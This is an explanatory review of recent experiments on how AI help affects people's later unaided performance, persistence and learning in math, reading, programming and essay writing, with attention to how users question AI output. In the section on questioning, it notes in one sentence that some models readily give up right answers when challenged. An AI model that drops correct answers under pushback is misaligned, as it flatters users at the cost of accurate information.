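*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments, with 1,222 people, on how AI help affects later work without it. One group worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other worked without AI. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People could skip a problem without penalty.

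| Task | People analysed | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Researchers often compare such gaps using Cohen's *d*, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People who had never had AI solved more problems, with *d* values of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42. People who had used AI skipped more problems, with values of 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42, though the 0.10 effect was not statistically significant.

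The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took unaided at the start. The gap in problems solved was six points in that experiment, compared with 17 in the first.

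Part of the remaining gap is a difference in effort. The researchers counted skipped fraction problems as unsolved, and the extra skips equaled about half of the gap in both fraction experiments. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect problems to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than before, but their experiments did not test this explanation. Annoyance at losing the AI may also have contributed. The comparison group in the second experiment lost a sidebar too, but it held only three worked examples they had already seen, a smaller loss than a tool that gives every answer.

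It is also unclear whether anyone lost a skill. The people without AI had just spent ten minutes practising fractions, and one of the three final problems was identical to one they had already tried, so the people with AI may only have missed the practice. Either way, they did worse on their own, but missed practice is easier to make up than a lost ability. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts for a day or builds up over years of use.

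### Hint-seekers and answer-seekers

At the end of the second fraction experiment, participants who had had the AI reported how they had mainly used it.

| Main use of the AI | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who had never had the AI, while people who asked for answers did significantly worse than both. The researchers randomly assigned who had the AI, but participants chose how to use it, so asking for hints may not be why people did better than those who asked for answers. Liu and colleagues caution that these differences are not necessarily causal.

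People who chose to ignore the AI solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems than people who never had it, although both groups practised in much the same way. Most likely, people who turn down answers are already better at fractions or more determined. A similar difference could account for much of the 11-point gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. The groups did not differ significantly on the opening test, which counts against this explanation, but the test had only three easy problems and may not have separated good participants from very good ones.

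Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar pattern among programmers. They had 52 people complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before, and randomly gave half of them a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (*d* = 0.74). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

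This comparison is randomised, so it is good evidence that having the assistant reduced what people learned from the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to criticise an AI's code themselves. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them some debugging.

Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI into six groups by how they had used it.

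| What they did with the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% |

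The first and last rows are the most relevant to advice about follow-up questions, because both groups kept questioning the AI after they had some code. The two people who asked questions to understand the code had the highest average score, and the four who had the AI find and fix the problems had the lowest. Asking the AI for a check may therefore teach users little if they never work out what was wrong.

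With only two and four people in these groups, however, one unusual participant could change either average a lot. The four who kept asking for checks may also have asked because they were already lost, rather than learned less because they asked. They took 31 minutes on average, the longest of any group. Anthropic states that the analysis does not establish a causal link between these habits and learning. Even if the habits did cause the differences in scores, the 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% average for people who had no AI, so their way of using it would have avoided a loss without adding much.

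In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) likewise distinguishes programmers who let AI replace their practice from those who use it alongside practice. Yao followed a larger group, 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Two users could submit equally good AI-assisted programs and still differ in what they had learned. These users also chose how to use AI, so the larger sample doesn't remove selection bias.

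### When researchers choose the kind of help

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) avoids that problem by assigning different kinds of AI help. Nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey took part in the experiment. They practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, and one group had only textbooks and notes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. A second group had GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of direct answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Both tools used GPT-4.

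| | Grades in practice, with AI | Grades afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

All of these figures are relative to the students without AI, so the 17% is a proportion of those students' grade. The programmers' scores, by contrast, differed by 17 percentage points.

This is the best evidence here that the kind of help matters, because students did not choose which version they used. It does not show which part of GPT Tutor mattered, since the tool had both the hints and the teachers' input. GPT Tutor also only prevented the harm. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that GPT Tutor users did much better in practice but scored no better on the later test than students who had practised alone.

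Users can also ask an ordinary chatbot for hints, but they can ask it for the answer at any time. GPT Tutor's design kept students from getting the answer that way. The experiment therefore supports building tools that withhold answers more than it supports telling people to ask only for hints.

AI access does not always reduce what people can do alone. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay about it, with some randomly allowed to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. The first test had only five questions, so 6.7 points is about a third of a question, but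 the effect is in the opposite direction from the one found for fractions and programming.

The task may explain the difference. People can study gene editing by asking a chatbot to explain it, but getting the answer to a fraction problem replaces the exercise. Students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. Their performance also affected their pay, and they knew they would have to demonstrate what they had learned, whereas Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on right answers.

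Contractor and Reyes found, as others have, that results within the AI group differed with how students used the AI. Students who mainly had it explain things kept their gains on the knowledge test a week later, while those who mainly had it write for them produced better essays at first but lost that advantage when they had to write unaided. The overall benefit of access comes from a randomised comparison, but the difference between these two groups does not, because the students chose how to use the AI.

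### How often users question the reasoning

Using AI critically can protect people only if they do it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to check each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of the conversations, pointed out that it might be missing context in 20.3%, and checked facts in 8.7%.

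All three were less common in the 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced something such as a document or a program.

| What the user did | Claude produced a document, program or similar | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Identified missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

The drop in questioning was 3.1 percentage points before rounding. ThePrint's *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026) wrongly reports that drop as the share of people who question. The actual figure was 13% of conversations, and the researchers did not count users.

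One explanation for the drop is that people see less need to question work that looks finished. But people who ask for a web page may have fewer facts to check than people who ask for legal analysis, and Anthropic acknowledges that users may test a program or show a draft to a colleague without mentioning it in the chat. The data are observational, come from the company that makes Claude, and exclude conversations without several exchanges. People who leave after the first answer haven't questioned it, so the share across all conversations is probably lower.

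Anthropic recommends staying in the conversation, partly because users questioned the reasoning in 17.9% of conversations in which they built on earlier replies and in only 3.2% of the rest. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, because a user who questions a reply is already building on it. The index also doesn't record whether users had good grounds for questioning the reasoning or whether the answer improved. Some models readily abandon right answers when challenged, so a higher rate of questioning isn't necessarily better.

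### Self-critique has not had this test

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to request self-critiques from an AI and then tested them without the AI. This is the main gap in the evidence on whether the advice protects people's own reasoning. Bastani and colleagues assigned students to a tool that gave hints, which is a different kind of help from self-critique. The experiments on forced reflection measured people's work while they still had the AI's suggestions. The 16 people who tried follow-up prompts on ChatGPT also had it open throughout, and they mostly did not change their answers.

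In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) had 36 master's students get an argument from a chatbot and then write at least 300 words against it without AI. One student used AI anyway, which left 35 texts. The researchers concluded from ratings by other students, a teacher and six models that the texts showed logical reasoning, an important part of critical thinking. But the study had no comparison group and no later test, so the students may have reasoned just as well before the assignment. It also didn't test the effect of asking AI for a critique, because the students wrote the critiques themselves.

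A trial might find that self-critique improves users' own reasoning or that it makes them more dependent on the AI. A user who reads that the discount on the coat applies to the raised price may get the next sum right alone. Another may learn only that the chatbot will find the mistake if asked, as perhaps happened to the programmers who kept requesting checks. To distinguish these effects, researchers could randomly assign people to receive the AI's answers without a critique, to request a critique of each one, to write their own critique first, or to work without AI. They would then need to test everyone unaided on new problems, immediately and again some weeks later, because a gap in scores that closes after a little practice would not be dependence.
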